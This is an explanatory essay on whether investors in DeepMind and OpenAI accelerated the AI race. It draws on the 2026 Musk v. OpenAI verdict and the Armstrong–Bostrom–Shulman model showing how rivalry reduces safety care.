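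He was badly wrong, but his colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about money. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it by 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI used the money to build much larger models and released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google rushed to release its own chatbot and merged its two main laboratories. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" a few months after ChatGPT's release.

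The charge that the investments sped up the race is most convincing in the case of OpenAI. Its founders wanted to catch DeepMind, which took a great deal of money, and they raised it in a way that pushed them towards selling products. Google sped up in response.

The investors' share of the blame for this is less clear. Without Thiel's early money, DeepMind might have started late or not at all, and Hassabis might never have met Musk, since they learned of each other's work at a Founders Fund conference. In that sense the fund's investment was one cause of OpenAI. But Google would still have had Hinton, Google Brain and a chief executive who didn't mind the idea of machines replacing people. Altman's May 2015 email was about Google in general, so he and Musk could still have started a company to compete with Google Brain.

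Musk's shares in DeepMind probably mattered less than his friendship with Hassabis and his failed bid. He wrote the email comparing the two companies to football teams after a dinner with Hassabis that he had found "extremely alarming", and he could have gone to that dinner without ever owning a share.

### The verdict, and xAI

Musk asked the court to award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's non-profit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. He lost on 18 May 2026. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called the verdict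 a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal, according to PBS. Because his claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, and it was never asked whether founding OpenAI had made AI more dangerous.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had sued to help xAI, the for-profit AI company he launched in 2023. A few months before the launch, he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. xAI was a reaction to OpenAI more than to DeepMind, but Musk's reasoning had not changed much since 2015. He thought the wrong people were ahead, so he would build the technology himself. Axios reports that the judge told the lawyers she suspected a number of people did not want to put humanity's future "in Mr. Musk's hands".

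### What a model of racing suggests

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race in 2013. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and 1, then chooses how much care to take, also between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care builds the AI first. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

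A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A rival's safe win is as good as the team's own when *e* is 0 and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a care level of 1/(*n* × *e*), capped at 1 (full care), where *e* is the enmity between teams. Taking a little more care makes a team's AI safer if it wins, but it wins only one time in *n*. The extra care also makes the team slightly more likely to lose, which it minds more when *e* is high. Care therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

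If every team knows everyone's skill, the race depends on the gap between the best two teams. The runner-up can see how much care it would have to give up to win, and will do so if the leader is too cautious. The most care the leader can take without tempting the runner-up is its lead divided by *e* (again up to a maximum of 1), which is very little in a close race. With *e* at 0.5, the average chance of disaster is as follows.

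| Number of teams | Nobody's skill known | Everybody's skill known |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

Adding competitors makes a disaster more likely in both columns. Surprisingly, so does giving the teams more knowledge of each other. The danger also grows with enmity. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill take full care when *e* is 0.5, but when *e* is 1 they have a 50 percent chance of disaster.

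The model fits the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI well. Musk helped add a team, and he wondered aloud whether his competitor was evil, which suggests a high level of enmity (*e* in the model). He also knew more about DeepMind than most people. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed because Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at the SpaceX meeting and then backed OpenAI. An investor who buys shares to keep watch on a laboratory may therefore make a race worse if he later joins a rival. Even false information can make a race worse. According to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of an untrue rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

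The percentages are not reliable forecasts. The full model also has a setting for how much skill matters compared with care, and when skill matters a great deal, teams can be careful without much reducing their chance of winning. Some kinds of care may not slow a company down at all, since customers also want AI that does what they ask. The model covers how careful the winner is but not how soon it wins, so it gives more support to the charge that the investors made AI less safe than to the charge that they made it come sooner.

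### Would there have been a race anyway?

Defenders can say that the investors had no part in the main technical breakthrough. Hinton and his students did their work at a Canadian university, and large companies were soon bidding for them. Even without Thiel's early investment, companies would have spent the next few years competing for people who understood deep learning.

Tallinn says his critics usually imply, wrongly, that AI would have come much more slowly without his investments. He is surely right about his money in DeepMind, which bought about 1 percent of a company that was already running. Funding may have mattered more in the race that began with language models. Google's researchers invented the transformer, but Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, could not persuade the company's leaders to pool their computing power and train one giant model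 until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such a vague project. Hao concludes that OpenAI's billionaire backing, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money made it unusual even in Silicon Valley. The critic who coined "moderate accelerationists" guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That guess can't be checked, but Google's hesitation makes it plausible.

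Another defence is that the investors picked founders who cared about safety. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building a technology he feared, because the aim was to "mitigate the downsides", not to pause development. Even Yudkowsky has said he generally credits Hassabis with understanding the danger better than many people. If somebody was going to build AGI, Hassabis was arguably a good person to do it. But this defence concerns who leads the race, and a careful leader has less room for caution when rivals are close behind. Hassabis wanted a single team partly for that reason.

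Some people who worry about AI also argue that speeding up early may have been safer than it sounds. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, thinks that if progress had been slower, unused computing power would have piled up, and developers could later have used it to make AI much more powerful very suddenly. In his view, using that computing power earlier made the change more gradual and gave everyone more time to get used to it. The weakness of this argument is that demand for AI chips also encourages manufacturers to make more of them, and the companies that raced to use the spare computing power ended up paying for far more of it.

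Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, and his biography also contains the claim that competition with China made it almost impossible to stop American companies from racing each other. One reviewer of the book disputes this. He points out that countries have signed treaties to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than America and China are now, and that Altman and Musk seem to have set off the race for reasons unrelated to China.

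The trial emails support the reviewer's account of Musk and Altman's motives. Both men were worried about Google, and above all about Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind there. A race might still have started without them, since AI was becoming too valuable for companies to ignore. But Google had the transformer for five years before ChatGPT and didn't hurry to sell a chatbot. Without a close competitor, it might have stayed cautious for some years longer.
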